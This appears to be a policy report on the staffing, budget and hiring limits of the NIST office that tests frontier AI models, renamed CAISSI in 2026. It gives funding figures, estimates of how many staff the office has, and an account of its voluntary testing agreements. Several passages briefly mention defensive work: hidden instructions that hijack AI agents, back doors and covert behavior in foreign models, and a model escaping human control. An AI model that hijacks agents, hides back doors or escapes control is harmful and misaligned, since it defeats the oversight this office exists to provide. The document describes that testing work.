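# Staffing, budget and state capacity of US civilian frontier AI oversight

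## The agencies, their tasks and what state capacity means

One small office in the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does most of the civilian oversight of frontier AI in the United States. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The office tests these models, sometimes before the public can use them, and writes guidance for the companies that build them. "Civilian" excludes the work of the armed forces and the intelligence agencies, which study AI models for their own purposes. The office has had three names since 2023. This report calls it "the Center" because its two latest names both begin with that word.

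### What state capacity means

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out what it has decided to do. It differs from legal authority, which is the permission or duty to act that the law gives an official. Suppose a city council requires every restaurant to pass a yearly inspection and gives a new office the right to enter kitchens and close dirty ones. If the council provides no money for inspectors, the office has full legal authority but no capacity to inspect kitchens.

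An office can also have a large staff but no legal powers. It may then learn a great deal about the firms it studies and still be unable to change what they do. A larger budget would not give it those powers, just as a new law does not by itself add staff.

The capacity of an office that tests AI models depends on money, people, expertise, access to the models and stable direction. Money pays for computing time as well as salaries. An office can have enough people and still lack expertise. Testing whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon takes a person who knows chemistry and a person who knows how to get the most out of the model, and ten capable generalists may not include either. A tester who can use only the public version of a model learns less about what the underlying model can do, because the company's safeguards interfere with the tests. Unlike the other components,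 access depends partly on authority, since a regulator can demand it but the Center has to ask for it. Stable direction means that leaders stay in post and tasks stay the same long enough for the staff to finish them.

### NIST and the Center

NIST is the federal government's measurement agency. It supplies laboratories with reference materials, runs time services, keeps a national database of software vulnerabilities and helps industries agree on technical standards. It is not a regulator. Companies generally follow its standards because they find them useful, or because a law or contract requires it.

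The Biden administration founded the Center inside NIST in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page.

The Trump administration kept the office but changed its name and purpose. In late May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on an early draft of the announcement, which left the office's responsibilities largely the same. The final name dropped the word "safety". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced it on 3 June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The date is inferred from *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), a statement by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In the statement, the group's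 Chris MacKenzie welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

That is fair about testing, but the Center's stated purpose changed. In a staff presentation that month, NIST (2025) described the Center as industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that the Center's new duties included representing American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The same article quotes Lutnick, who a week before the announcement imagined a place where a company could have someone check whether a model is safe, and added, "we're not going to regulate it".

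### The name of autumn 2026

The Center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name follows from an executive order that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI". The Center most likely changed its name the next day, since its careers page was last updated on 30 September and uses the new name throughout. NIST revised its general topic page on AI the same afternoon, and that page is now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Reuters was using the Center's new name by 12 October, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

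The order uses "superintelligence" (SI) to mean whatever federal law already defines as AI, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*. That definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans have set, which would include a spam filter. AI developers, however, typically use the term for a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. When NIST writes that the Center evaluates "SI systems", it therefore means the AI systems that the Center was already evaluating.

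Both vocabularies remain in use. *The government stops saying AI* (Inside the Suits, 2026) notes that the order exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and sets no deadline for agencies to switch. The order gave the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November 2026 to propose a legal definition of the new term. The State Department adopted the wording in October but left legal language and historical records unchanged, according to *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026). In December, Giella found that some agencies still wrote "AI".

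### What the Center does

Most of the Center's assignments come from America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released on 23 July 2025. According to a March briefing by NIST (2026), the plan recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* counts seventeen "taskings" for the Center and sorts them into six kinds. The examples below come from the March briefing and from NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, a recruitment notice of December 2025.

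| Kind of tasking | Examples of the work |
|---|---|
| Measurement science | Checking whether benchmarks are statistically valid, estimating the uncertainty of a score, and assessing the use of one model to grade another's answers |
| National security evaluations | Testing how far models can help with hacking, chemistry and biology |
| Security research | Attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, such as hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent |
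| Analysis of global competition | Comparing American and foreign models, and measuring political bias in foreign ones |
| Voluntary standards | Writing guidelines for companies and agencies, for example on running automated evaluations |
| Coordination between agencies | Chairing a taskforce on national security testing, whose members include the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security |

Some of these jobs, such as writing a guideline, end when the staff publish a version revised after public comment. Evaluation is ongoing, because each new model needs fresh tests and better models make old tests too easy. The plan's instruction for national security evaluations is to "build, maintain, and update as necessary", which ties the Center's workload to the pace at which companies release models.

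NIST describes the seventeen taskings as still relevant under the Center's new name and lists six teams to carry them out: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. It notes that none of the six is hiring, and no team has had open recruitment since at least the end of September. This does not prove a shortage, since the teams may be fully staffed.

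The Center's formal mission is somewhat wider than the tasks assigned to it. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists six functions. The Center is to focus its unclassified evaluations of national security risks on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also looks for back doors and other covert behavior in foreign adversaries' systems. The phrase "demonstrable risks" favors dangers that a test can show today over more speculative ones, such as a future model that escapes human control, although the list does not forbid work on those.

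### Voluntary agreements and their limits

Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, takes place under voluntary agreements with companies, mainly memoranda of understanding. According to NIST, a memorandum gives the Center privileged access to models before and after release and lets the two sides share results confidentially so that the company can improve its safeguards. The company also waives its terms of service so that the Center's staff can try to break through those safeguards. The Center gets private benchmarks and data through research agreements with outside organizations, including the evaluator METR and the think tank RAND.

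The Center cannot compel access to a model or block its release. If a company declines to sign an agreement, or signs one but hands over a model too late for serious testing, the Center can do little more than object. No one is obliged to act on a bad test result.

Trump's most detailed order on frontier models kept to this approach. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), instructs several departments to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. NIST is only consulted on the design, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also specifies that the section on the framework does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance,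 or permitting requirement" for new models. The administration's stated reason is that burdensome regulation would stifle American innovation.

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, compares the Center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and prescribes national safety standards. The Center can test AI models if their developers give it access, but it cannot impose requirements on them.

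The Center needs no permission to test open-weight models, which anyone can download, and it has tested Chinese ones, including DeepSeek V4 Pro in an evaluation NIST lists from April 2026. It therefore depends on goodwill mainly for testing closed models, which include the leading American ones. The Center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement. Its findings could influence purchases even without regulatory power, since a buyer can turn down a product that tests badly, though the decision would remain the buyer's.

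### The other AI work at NIST

The Center does only part of NIST's work on AI, and confusing the two leads to wrong numbers. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory has its own AI program. In the briefing of March 2026, NIST presented the Center and this program side by side, under different managers. The laboratory works on measuring whether AI systems are trustworthy, on technical standards and on useful applications. Its projects include tests of generative AI across text, images, video and code, and a program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, which helps organizations evaluate the systems they use.

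The Center concentrates on frontier models, national security and competition with China. It reports directly to the NIST director and so is outside the laboratory, although ABC News reported in November 2026 that the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to the White House too. The Center's work overlaps with the laboratory's, since both write guidance on evaluation and work on tasks from the Action Plan. A budget or staffing figure for "AI at NIST" may include the laboratory, and even NIST's own use of AI tools in its offices, so it is a poor guide to the Center alone.

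### How a federal office gets money and posts

A presidential plan can assign an office seventeen tasks without providing money for them. Executive orders have the same limit, and Executive Order 14409 includes the usual condition that agencies shall implement it ["subject to the availability of appropriations"]. The money has to come from Congress, which acts through two kinds of law. An authorization permits a program and may set a spending level for it, but provides no money. An appropriation provides money for a fiscal year, which runs from October to September, so fiscal year 2027 began on 1 October 2026. An office inside a larger agency, like the Center, can run without its own authorization, on a share of its parent's appropriation.

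An obligation is money that an agency has legally committed to spend, such as by signing a contract. Obligations can fall short of the appropriation when hiring is slow or a contract is delayed. For example, Congress might authorize $30 million for an office and appropriate $20 million, of which the agency obligates $16 million by the end of September. The press could report any of these figures as the office's budget, but only the $16 million shows how much the office put to use.

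Staff numbers need the same care, because they can count positions, full-time equivalents or people. A position is an authorized post, whether or not anyone holds it. A full-time equivalent, or FTE, is one year of full-time work actually done. If an office has twenty positions, with twelve filled all year, four filled for six months and four left empty, it uses fourteen FTEs. It could still have sixteen people working there in the last month of the year. People on loan from universities or other agencies can raise that headcount further without filling any of the office's positions.

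## The budget and the number of posts

The Center has no account of its own in the federal budget. Its money comes from a NIST account, Scientific and Technical Research and Services, which pays for the agency's laboratories. NIST reports a line for artificial intelligence within that account, which the Center shares with the Information Technology Laboratory's AI program. The Center has had about $10 million a year since fiscal 2024, which was roughly a fifth of the AI line in 2026.

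The table compares the two in millions of dollars. The figures for the AI line come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* of April 2026.

| Fiscal year | The Center | AI line: appropriation | AI line: obligations | AI line: posts | AI line: FTEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | up to 10 | – | – | – | – |
| 2025 | about 10 | 51.0 | 38.2 | 81 | 67 |
| 2026 | 10 to 11 | 56.0 | 70.0 (planned) | 93 | 82 |
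| 2027 (request) | 27 | 73.0 | 73.0 (planned) | 127 | 111 |

The AI line has no comparable figures for 2024 because NIST redrew its categories for the 2027 request. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing paper for a hearing, explains that NIST divided the research account among seven new budget programs. The new accounts do not separate the Center's obligations from the laboratory's, so they show how much the Center could spend but not how much it spent.

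### The first $10 million

The Center started on money that NIST already had. For fiscal 2024, Congress cut the agency's research funding from $890 million to $857 million. NIST planned to use up to $10 million of the $857 million to launch the institute, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Szakal, 2024), a set of slides for the agency's advisers. Budget officials call moving existing money from one use to another "reprogramming". The Center's money therefore came out of other laboratory work, on top of the $33 million cut.

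FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* reported in July 2024 that Congress had given NIST up to $10 million to set up the institute. Congress did allow that spending, but NIST's research total still fell, and NIST was free to spend less than $10 million on the institute.

Axios' *House GOP budget proposals fall short for tech agencies* (2024) covered a May 2024 House hearing at which Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, described the effects of the cuts. NIST had frozen hiring and let go of students and postdoctoral researchers who worked on electric vehicle, clinical and biological standards. Locascio said NIST was on track to meet its deadlines under President Biden's executive order on AI, but that it would be "very, very tough moving forward" without more funding.

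Representatives Haley Stevens, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, asked for another $10 million for the institute, FedScoop reported, but Congress did not grant it. Obernolte later sponsored a bill to write the Center into law and authorize its funding, and a House committee advanced the bill in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

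### The large request for fiscal 2025

The Biden administration had asked for much more in March 2024. In its budget submission for fiscal 2025, NIST (2024) requested $47.7 million for AI on top of an existing $35.0 million, and 44 posts on top of 28. The money was for the institute and for NIST's wider AI research and standards work, but the submission did not give separate amounts for each.

Other sources give different figures for the same budget. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed $50 million for the institute in its *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024). That figure appears to be the $47.7 million rounded up, with all of it assigned to the institute. The figure in the president's budget, from the Office of Management and Budget, was $65 million, but it covered AI work across the Commerce Department.

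Most of the $47.7 million would have gone to people outside NIST, with $14.0 million for grants and $13.5 million for research contracts, together 58 percent of the total. Pay and benefits for the new staff would have taken 12 percent.

Congress provided none of the increase. It passed a full-year continuing resolution for fiscal 2025 instead of a regular budget. The resolution became law on 15 March 2025 and extended the 2024 funding arrangements to the end of September, according to Public Knowledge's *FY26 NIST Funding Coalition Letter House* (2025). NIST's research funding stayed at $857.2 million.

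NIST now reports 81 AI posts for 2025, compared with 28 in the 2024 submission, but the newer categories evidently cover more of the agency's staff. The two figures are therefore not comparable, and the difference is not evidence that NIST hired 53 AI specialists in a year of flat funding.

The Trump administration requested no increase for any NIST program in fiscal 2026, and NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* proposed cutting the agency's research funding to $707 million. Congress rejected most of that cut and provided $843.9 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, March 2026 slides). In a letter to the House appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other organizations put the AI portion at $55 million, including $10 million for the Center. NIST's own figures are $56.0 million and $11 million. Congress may have set minimums that NIST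 then exceeded, but neither source explains the extra million.

### The Technology Modernization Fund

The Center also received money from outside NIST's budget. The General Services Administration (GSA) manages the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for information technology projects across the government. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) reports that the fund awarded the institute $10 million in July 2024. GSA reasoned that federal agencies had no standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them, and that one central tester would be cheaper than many separate ones.

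NIST's accounts for fiscal 2025 show only $4.3 million from GSA, labeled "IT modernization". This is almost certainly the second installment of the $10 million award, not a reduced version of it. NIST's submission for fiscal 2026 records a $5.7 million transfer from GSA in fiscal 2024 for the same stated purpose, and the two payments total exactly $10.0 million. Neither entry names the Center, but the payer, dates and total all match, and GSA describes the fund's support as incremental.

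NIST still had the entire first installment of $5.7 million when fiscal 2024 ended, about ten weeks after GSA's announcement, so the Center could not begin to use the money until fiscal 2025.

Stevens welcomed the award but called it a "one-time grant", and NIST's accounts show no further transfer from GSA in 2026. The Center could draw on up to $30 million over its first two fiscal years, or $15 million a year on average. In 2026 it had $10 million or $11 million, plus any money left over from earlier years. The total available to it therefore probably fell that year, although its regular budget did not.

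### Empty posts and unspent money

NIST obligated $38.2 million of the $51.0 million it had for AI in fiscal 2025. The remaining $12.8 million was more than the Center's budget for the year, though the accounts do not show how much of it was the Center's. NIST used only 67 FTEs for its 81 AI posts.

| Line in fiscal 2025 | FTEs as a share of posts | Obligations as a share of the appropriation |
|---|---|---|
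| Artificial intelligence | 83% | 75% |
| Quantum science | 83% | 97% |
| Biotechnology | 83% | 98% |
| Whole research account | 83% | 98% |

The identical staffing percentages are suspicious, because separate fields seldom have the same share of vacant posts. When NIST redrew its budget programs, it may have used a formula to divide its total staff time among them. If so, the 67 FTEs are an estimate, and the true vacancy rate for AI could be higher or lower than 17 percent. Obligations vary from line to line, so they are better evidence that something held back AI spending in particular.

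NIST has not explained the AI shortfall, but several known obstacles could have contributed to it. The most obvious is late budgets. Congress settled fiscal 2025 funding five and a half months into the year, and the fiscal 2026 law also came after that year had begun.

Even after the president signs an appropriation, the agency cannot use the money right away. It first has to draft a spend plan, a detailed account of how it will use the funds. The Commerce Department and the White House budget office review the plan, and Congress approves it before the funds reach NIST, according to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion*. The fiscal 2026 plan was under review in the executive branch on 27 March 2026. A later set of slides, *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), shows that it was still there on 16 June, with three and a half months left in the fiscal year.

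NIST kept working during that time, so it had some money. But a manager who doesn't know the final amount has good reason to put off new contracts and permanent hires. One-time money such as the GSA award creates a similar problem, because a permanent employee still needs a salary after the award runs out.

Limits on hiring add to the delay. NIST froze hiring in 2024 because of the budget cuts, and federal workforce cuts followed in 2025. The research account had 2,675 posts in 2025 and 2,450 in 2026. AI gained 12 posts in 2026, but NIST still had to fill them under federal pay and hiring rules.

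NIST carried $81 million of unspent research funding over from 2025 to 2026. It planned to obligate $70.0 million for AI in 2026, $14 million more than that year's appropriation, which would have required raising its AI obligations by 83 percent in one year. That looks ambitious for an agency whose spend plan was still under review in June.

### The request for fiscal 2027

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress for another $16.05 million and 34 posts to expand the Center. This was the only increase in NIST's 2027 request, which would reduce the agency's total budget from $1,847 million to $854 million. About two-thirds of that reduction would come from dropping one-time projects that members of Congress had added, but funding for quantum science, biotechnology and most other research would also fall.

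About $11 million of the increase, separate from the $11 million the Center already has, would pay for rapid tests of American and foreign models. The other $5 million would go to research and to publishing evaluations that promote "frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". With the increase, NIST expects to publish eight reports on frontier models in 2027 and twelve a year from 2029, compared with four in 2027 and five in 2029 without it.

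The job titles show how the government's priorities changed between the two large requests. In 2024 NIST wanted to add ten social scientists, along with computer scientists and IT specialists. The 2027 list has five AI research scientists, five scientists for AI evaluations and two senior specialists in cyber offense, but no social scientists. It also has two physical scientists but no post titled biologist, although the Center is supposed to test for biological threats.

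#### How 34 posts become 25 FTEs

Salaries for all 34 posts would cost $4.95 million over a full year. NIST deducts 25 percent for "lapse", an allowance for vacant posts. A quarter of 34 is 8.5, which NIST rounds to 9, leaving 25 FTEs. The same deduction reduces salaries to $3.71 million. Filling every post three months into the fiscal year would have the same effect.

Benefits such as health insurance and pensions add $1.37 million. Pay and benefits together come to $5.08 million, or 32 percent of the increase. The next table shows, in millions of dollars, where the rest would go and compares it with the fiscal 2025 request.

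| Use | 2025 request | Share | 2027 request | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 4.32 | 9% | 3.71 | 23% |
| Benefits | 1.38 | 3% | 1.37 | 9% |
| Research and development contracts | 13.45 | 28% | 2.96 | 18% |
| Other services from outside the government | 3.76 | 8% | 2.13 | 13% |
| Communications, utilities and similar charges | 5.09 | 11% | 1.92 | 12% |
| Equipment | 2.78 | 6% | 1.83 | 11% |
| Grants | 14.00 | 29% | 0.83 | 5% |
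| Everything else | 2.93 | 6% | 1.30 | 8% |
| Total | 47.70 | | 16.05 | |

The 2027 request is a third as large as the 2025 request but includes three-quarters as many posts, so the two are fairly close in the number of specialists working inside the government. Nearly all of the extra money in the 2025 request was for contracts, grants and other non-staff costs.

Neither request has a row for computing, which is a major cost of testing AI models. NIST probably spreads this cost over the rows for outside services, utilities and equipment. If so, the 2027 request contains at most $5.9 million for computing, and that sum must also cover everything else in those three rows.

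The lapse allowance makes the new staff look cheaper than they would be later. If NIST filled all 34 posts for a whole year, and benefits stayed in proportion to salaries, their cost would rise to about $6.8 million, or 42 percent of the increase. Unless Congress then added money, the Center would have to spend $1.7 million less on contracts, equipment and other needs.

#### Why the total is $27 million in one document and $28 million in another

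NIST's budget submission puts the Center's total under the request at $27 million, while the slides that Gates and Szakal presented in June 2026 put it at $28 million. Both start from the Center's existing $11 million, so the difference is in the size of the increase.

The submission adds $16.053 million. The slides add $17.0 million, which is the growth of NIST's entire AI line, from $56.0 million to $73.0 million. The House Science Committee's briefing paper splits that growth into $16.053 million to expand the Center and $0.947 million for "adjustments", which cover rising costs across the whole line, such as health insurance and earlier pay raises. The slides therefore seem to include in the Center's increase a cost adjustment that it shares with the laboratory. The better figure for the Center is $27 million.

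### The stopgap now in force

Congress has not passed a regular budget for fiscal 2027. On 1 September 2026 the House approved a short continuing resolution that had already passed the Senate (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). It funds the government through 11 December. *Shutdown threat lifted as House passes stopgap spending bill* (Heckman 2026) described it as a way to give Congress more time to agree on a full spending package.

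That agreement has not been reached. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that neither chamber had finished the twelve annual spending bills at the end of November. A continuing resolution generally keeps agencies at their existing funding levels. For the Center, that means about $11 million a year, provided for part of the year at a time, and no new money for the 34 posts.

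Another extension is the most likely next step. Republican Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March, and the White House reportedly suggested 31 March. Lawmakers can attach exceptions that give certain programs more than their previous funding level. The White House has asked for several, including for missile defense and wildfires, but Trapnell does not mention one for the Center.

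An extension to the end of March would use up half of the fiscal year. Even if Congress then approved the full request and NIST filled all 34 posts on 1 April, the posts would yield 17 FTEs in fiscal 2027, compared with 25 in NIST's plan. The time needed to review the spend plan and recruit staff would lower that number further.

Congress may not approve the request. A House bill would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the administration's $729.2 million, according to Gates and Szakal. Their slides do not show how much of the House total is for AI. If the House wants to protect fields that the administration would cut, such as quantum science, it will have less money to expand the Center.

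### How many people work at the Center

NIST publishes no headcount for the Center. Its budget documents give staff numbers only for the AI line, which has 93 posts in 2026. That figure is a loose upper limit on the Center's employees, because some of the posts belong to the laboratory and some are empty.

The Center's budget allows a narrower estimate. In the 2027 request, one FTE costs NIST about $203,000 in pay and benefits. How many people $11 million can support depends on how much of it goes to staff.

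| Assumption for fiscal 2026 | Employees, in FTEs |
|---|---|
| The Center spends its whole budget on staff | 54 |
| It spends two-thirds on staff | 36 |
| It spends 32 percent on staff, as in the 2027 request | 17 |
| It has the same share of the AI line's FTEs as of its money | 16 |

These are estimates calculated from NIST's April 2026 figures, not headcounts. The first is unrealistic because it leaves no money for computing, contracts or travel. The last two agree closely, but both assume that the Center divides its money much as the rest of NIST does. The Center could well spend a larger share of its money on staff than the laboratory does, especially if the laboratory gives more grants to universities. A reasonable range is therefore 16 to 36 employees, though the true number could be higher if the Center has money left over from earlier years.

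On that estimate, the 25 FTEs in the 2027 request would enlarge the Center's staff by at least two-thirds and might more than double it. Divided evenly among the Center's six teams, the current staff would come to only three to six people per team, including managers and administrators, so one resignation could remove a third of a team.

More people may work for the Center than its FTE count shows, because FTEs cover only the agency's own employees. Contractors work for a company that bills NIST, so their cost appears under services or contracts. Guest researchers usually stay on the payroll of a university or another institution, and specialists on loan from other agencies or nonprofits may stay on their employer's payroll. NIST publishes no total for any of these groups at the Center, and the budget doesn't include enough information to estimate them. The 34 posts in the 2027 request are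 all for full-time permanent employees.

Staff pages offer a little more evidence, because NIST puts the label "(Fed)" after the names of federal employees. *Jodi Casabianca* (2026), the NIST page of a research scientist on the applied systems team, shows this label. Counting such pages would give a minimum number of employees on the day of the count, because it would miss anyone without a page.

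The Center was still looking for people earlier in 2026. Smith (2026) reported in *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* that it invited AI experts in March to express interest in working there, and NIST created Casabianca's page in June. NIST has not explained why recruitment had stopped by the end of September, but a pause would make sense because the Center was about to enter the new fiscal year on a ten-week stopgap, with no money for additional posts.

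## Pay and hiring rules for AI specialists

Even with funding for a post, the Center has to fill it under federal personnel rules, which give the public a fair chance at government jobs but slow hiring and limit pay. Congress and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency, have created many exceptions to these rules, and NIST has used several of them for the Center.

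### An ordinary federal hire

Most permanent civil servants enter through the competitive service, in which applicants respond to a public notice and the agency ranks them. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* explains that the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets the standards and agencies run the process. OPM's hiring roadmap, a model timetable for agencies, allows 80 days from when a manager confirms the need for a new employee to that employee's first day.

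| Step | What happens | Days in the model | How the agency can lose an AI specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The manager confirms the need, and personnel staff settle the job description and write the notice | 10 | The job never opens |
| Posting | The notice appears on the federal jobs site | 10 | The specialist never sees it, or finds the application rules off-putting |
| Rating | Personnel staff screen and rank the applicants | 16 | Staff without technical knowledge reject a strong applicant |
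| Selection | The manager interviews, chooses and makes a tentative offer | 18 | A company makes an offer first |
| Vetting | The agency begins a background check | 10 | A security clearance takes months |
| Start | The agency makes a final offer and the recruit leaves the old job | 16 | The recruit gets tired of waiting |

Agencies took longer than this in practice, averaging 101 days in fiscal 2024, according to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals*, which set a target of 80 days for 2026 and 2027. Such averages can be unreliable. The inspector general of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that GAO's hiring figures for 2024 left out some employees and used inaccurate dates. GAO's *Time to Hire* (2026) also notes that a shorter process could reduce the risk of losing qualified candidates to other employers.

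The average also leaves out any delay before the manager confirms the need. If NIST waits four months for its spend plan and then hires someone in 80 days, it meets the target even though the Center was short a person for more than six months.

Getting approval to hire has become harder since 2025. Agencies restricted hiring for most positions that year (GAO, *Federal Agency Workforce Changes*, 2026), and OPM said the hiring freeze allowed only "mission-critical roles". In February 2026 guidance, OPM (2026) told agency leaders to draw up a hiring plan at the start of each fiscal year and again every quarter. A strategic hiring committee in each agency also reviews and approves selections. A manager may therefore need permission twice, once to open a job and again to hire the chosen candidate.

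The rating step is a particular problem for technical jobs. By OPM's count, agencies tested applicants' skills for only about 20 percent of positions in 2024. The target for 2027 is 100 percent. Without a skills test, personnel staff have to judge a machine learning engineer mainly from a résumé and the engineer's own answers to a questionnaire.

Delays continue after a manager has found a suitable candidate. OPM has asked agencies to help it remove several causes of slow selections, none of them related to salary: the availability of interview panels, questions about job classification, confirmation of funding, the start of security checks and onboarding capacity.

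### Ways around the ordinary procedure

Some special hiring routes speed up selection, some raise the pay limit, and others bring in people who stay on another employer's payroll. NIST can combine them. In the table, "U.S.C." means the U.S. Code, the collection of federal laws, and "C.F.R." means the Code of Federal Regulations.

| Route | Legal source | Pay ceiling in 2026 | Longest appointment |
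|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's pay bands | Laws of 1986 and 1996 | $197,200 | Permanent |
| Direct hire | 5 U.S.C. 3304 | That of the job's usual pay system | Permanent |
| Critical technical experts | 15 U.S.C. 275 | About $290,000 | No limit in the law |
| Critical position pay | 5 U.S.C. 5377 | $253,100 | No limit in the law |
| Senior scientific posts | 5 U.S.C. 3104 and 5376 | About $228,000 | Permanent |
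| Excepted appointment (Schedule A) | 5 C.F.R. 213 | That of the job's usual pay system | Depends on the program |
| Term appointment | 5 C.F.R. 316 | That of the job's usual pay system | Usually four years |
| Special government employee | 18 U.S.C. 202 | Depends on the appointment | 130 days in any 365 |
| IPA assignment | 5 U.S.C. 3371–3376 | Depends on the agreement | Two years, renewable for two more |
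| Detail from another agency | 31 U.S.C. 1535 | That of the home agency | Depends on the agreement |

Of these laws, only the authority for critical technical experts has a fixed end date. It expires on 9 August 2027, but OPM can also set an end date when it approves direct hire for a particular occupation.

#### NIST's pay bands

Most federal agencies use the General Schedule, a pay scale with 15 grades of ten steps each. NIST began testing its own system in the late 1980s, and Congress made it permanent in 1996. NIST explained in 2008 that its system sorts jobs by career path and broad pay band instead of by grade. A manager can offer a new hire any salary within the band and later raise it for good performance.

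NIST pays scientists and engineers in Washington $121,785 to $187,093 in band IV and $169,279 to $197,200 in band V, according to the 2026 pay chart for its *Alternative Personnel Management System*. Band IV corresponds to grades 13 and 14 of the General Schedule, and band V to grade 15. The system makes it easier to offer a good starting salary, but its ceiling is the same as grade 15's, so NIST cannot outbid other agencies for its best people.

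#### Direct hire

An agency can use direct hire when OPM has found a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need. It must still publish a notice, but it can appoint any qualified applicant without ranking the others or applying veterans' preference.

The Center has relied on this route. NIST cited "a severe shortage of candidates" in a notice for a member of technical staff on the frontier assessment team, and again when it sought a specialist in biological AI models and a senior specialist in offensive hacking.

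Direct hire mainly shortens the rating step, which accounts for 16 of the 80 days in OPM's hiring model. Personnel staff still have to check that each applicant meets the minimum requirements, and well-qualified displaced federal employees keep their priority. Direct hire doesn't shorten approval, vetting or onboarding, and it doesn't change the pay ceiling.

Some of the minimum requirements suit AI work poorly. NIST classified the frontier assessment job as information technology, a category that requires every applicant to show competence in "customer service". A doctorate in machine learning doesn't help an applicant qualify for that job, so applicants must show a year of relevant experience in a résumé of at most two pages. The hacking job, by contrast, requires a bachelor's degree in computer science, or a degree with enough mathematics and computing courses, which excludes skilled hackers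 who never finished college.

#### Critical technical experts

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 gave NIST the authority to appoint scientists, engineers and other professionals without following the usual laws on appointment, classification and pay. Their pay cannot exceed the vice president's official salary. Title 15 of the U.S. Code limits NIST to 15 such experts.

The cap applies to the whole agency, so the Center has to share the positions with fields such as quantum science and semiconductors. NIST budgeted all 34 positions in its 2027 request at ordinary pay band rates, which suggests it does not plan to fill them under this authority. The Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* would double the cap and extend the authority to 2035.

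Other hiring authorities have had looser limits. The Department of Energy may appoint up to 60 specialists under a similar law, the U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel*. That law sets a lower salary ceiling but allows extra payments. NIST could once bring in up to 200 temporary experts or consultants a year for urgent or short projects, but that authority lapsed in September 2010, according to notes in the U.S. Code (2021).

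#### Critical position pay and senior scientific posts

A 1990 law lets any agency ask OPM to approve higher pay for a position that is critical to its mission and requires exceptional expertise. In 2026, that pay can't exceed $253,100 without the president's written approval. OPM's approval changes only the salary, so the agency still needs a way to appoint the person.

Senior scientific posts are for leading researchers who do not manage a large staff. They pay up to about $228,000 if OPM has certified the agency's performance appraisal system, and up to about $210,000 otherwise. OPM controls how many of these posts each agency gets. They suit established scientists better than young engineers who are very good at getting the most out of new models.

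#### Excepted and term appointments

Jobs in the excepted service fall outside the competitive hiring procedure, though veterans' preference still applies to most of them. Schedule A is OPM's list of excepted-service jobs for which ordinary examinations are impractical. The US Tech Force, a recruitment program, uses Schedule A.

A term appointment, which ends on a set date, helps an office that has money for a few years but cannot promise a permanent job. NIST offered the frontier assessment job as a term appointment, with extensions of up to four years without a new competition. A candidate with a permanent job elsewhere may see the end date as a drawback, though AI specialists change employers often enough that four years may not seem short.

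#### Special government employees and people on loan

A special government employee works for the government for no more than 130 days in any 365. This legal status carries somewhat lighter ethics rules, but the agency still needs a separate authority to appoint and pay the person. A professor could use it to help the Center design a test while keeping a university post, but it would not suit someone running evaluations all year.

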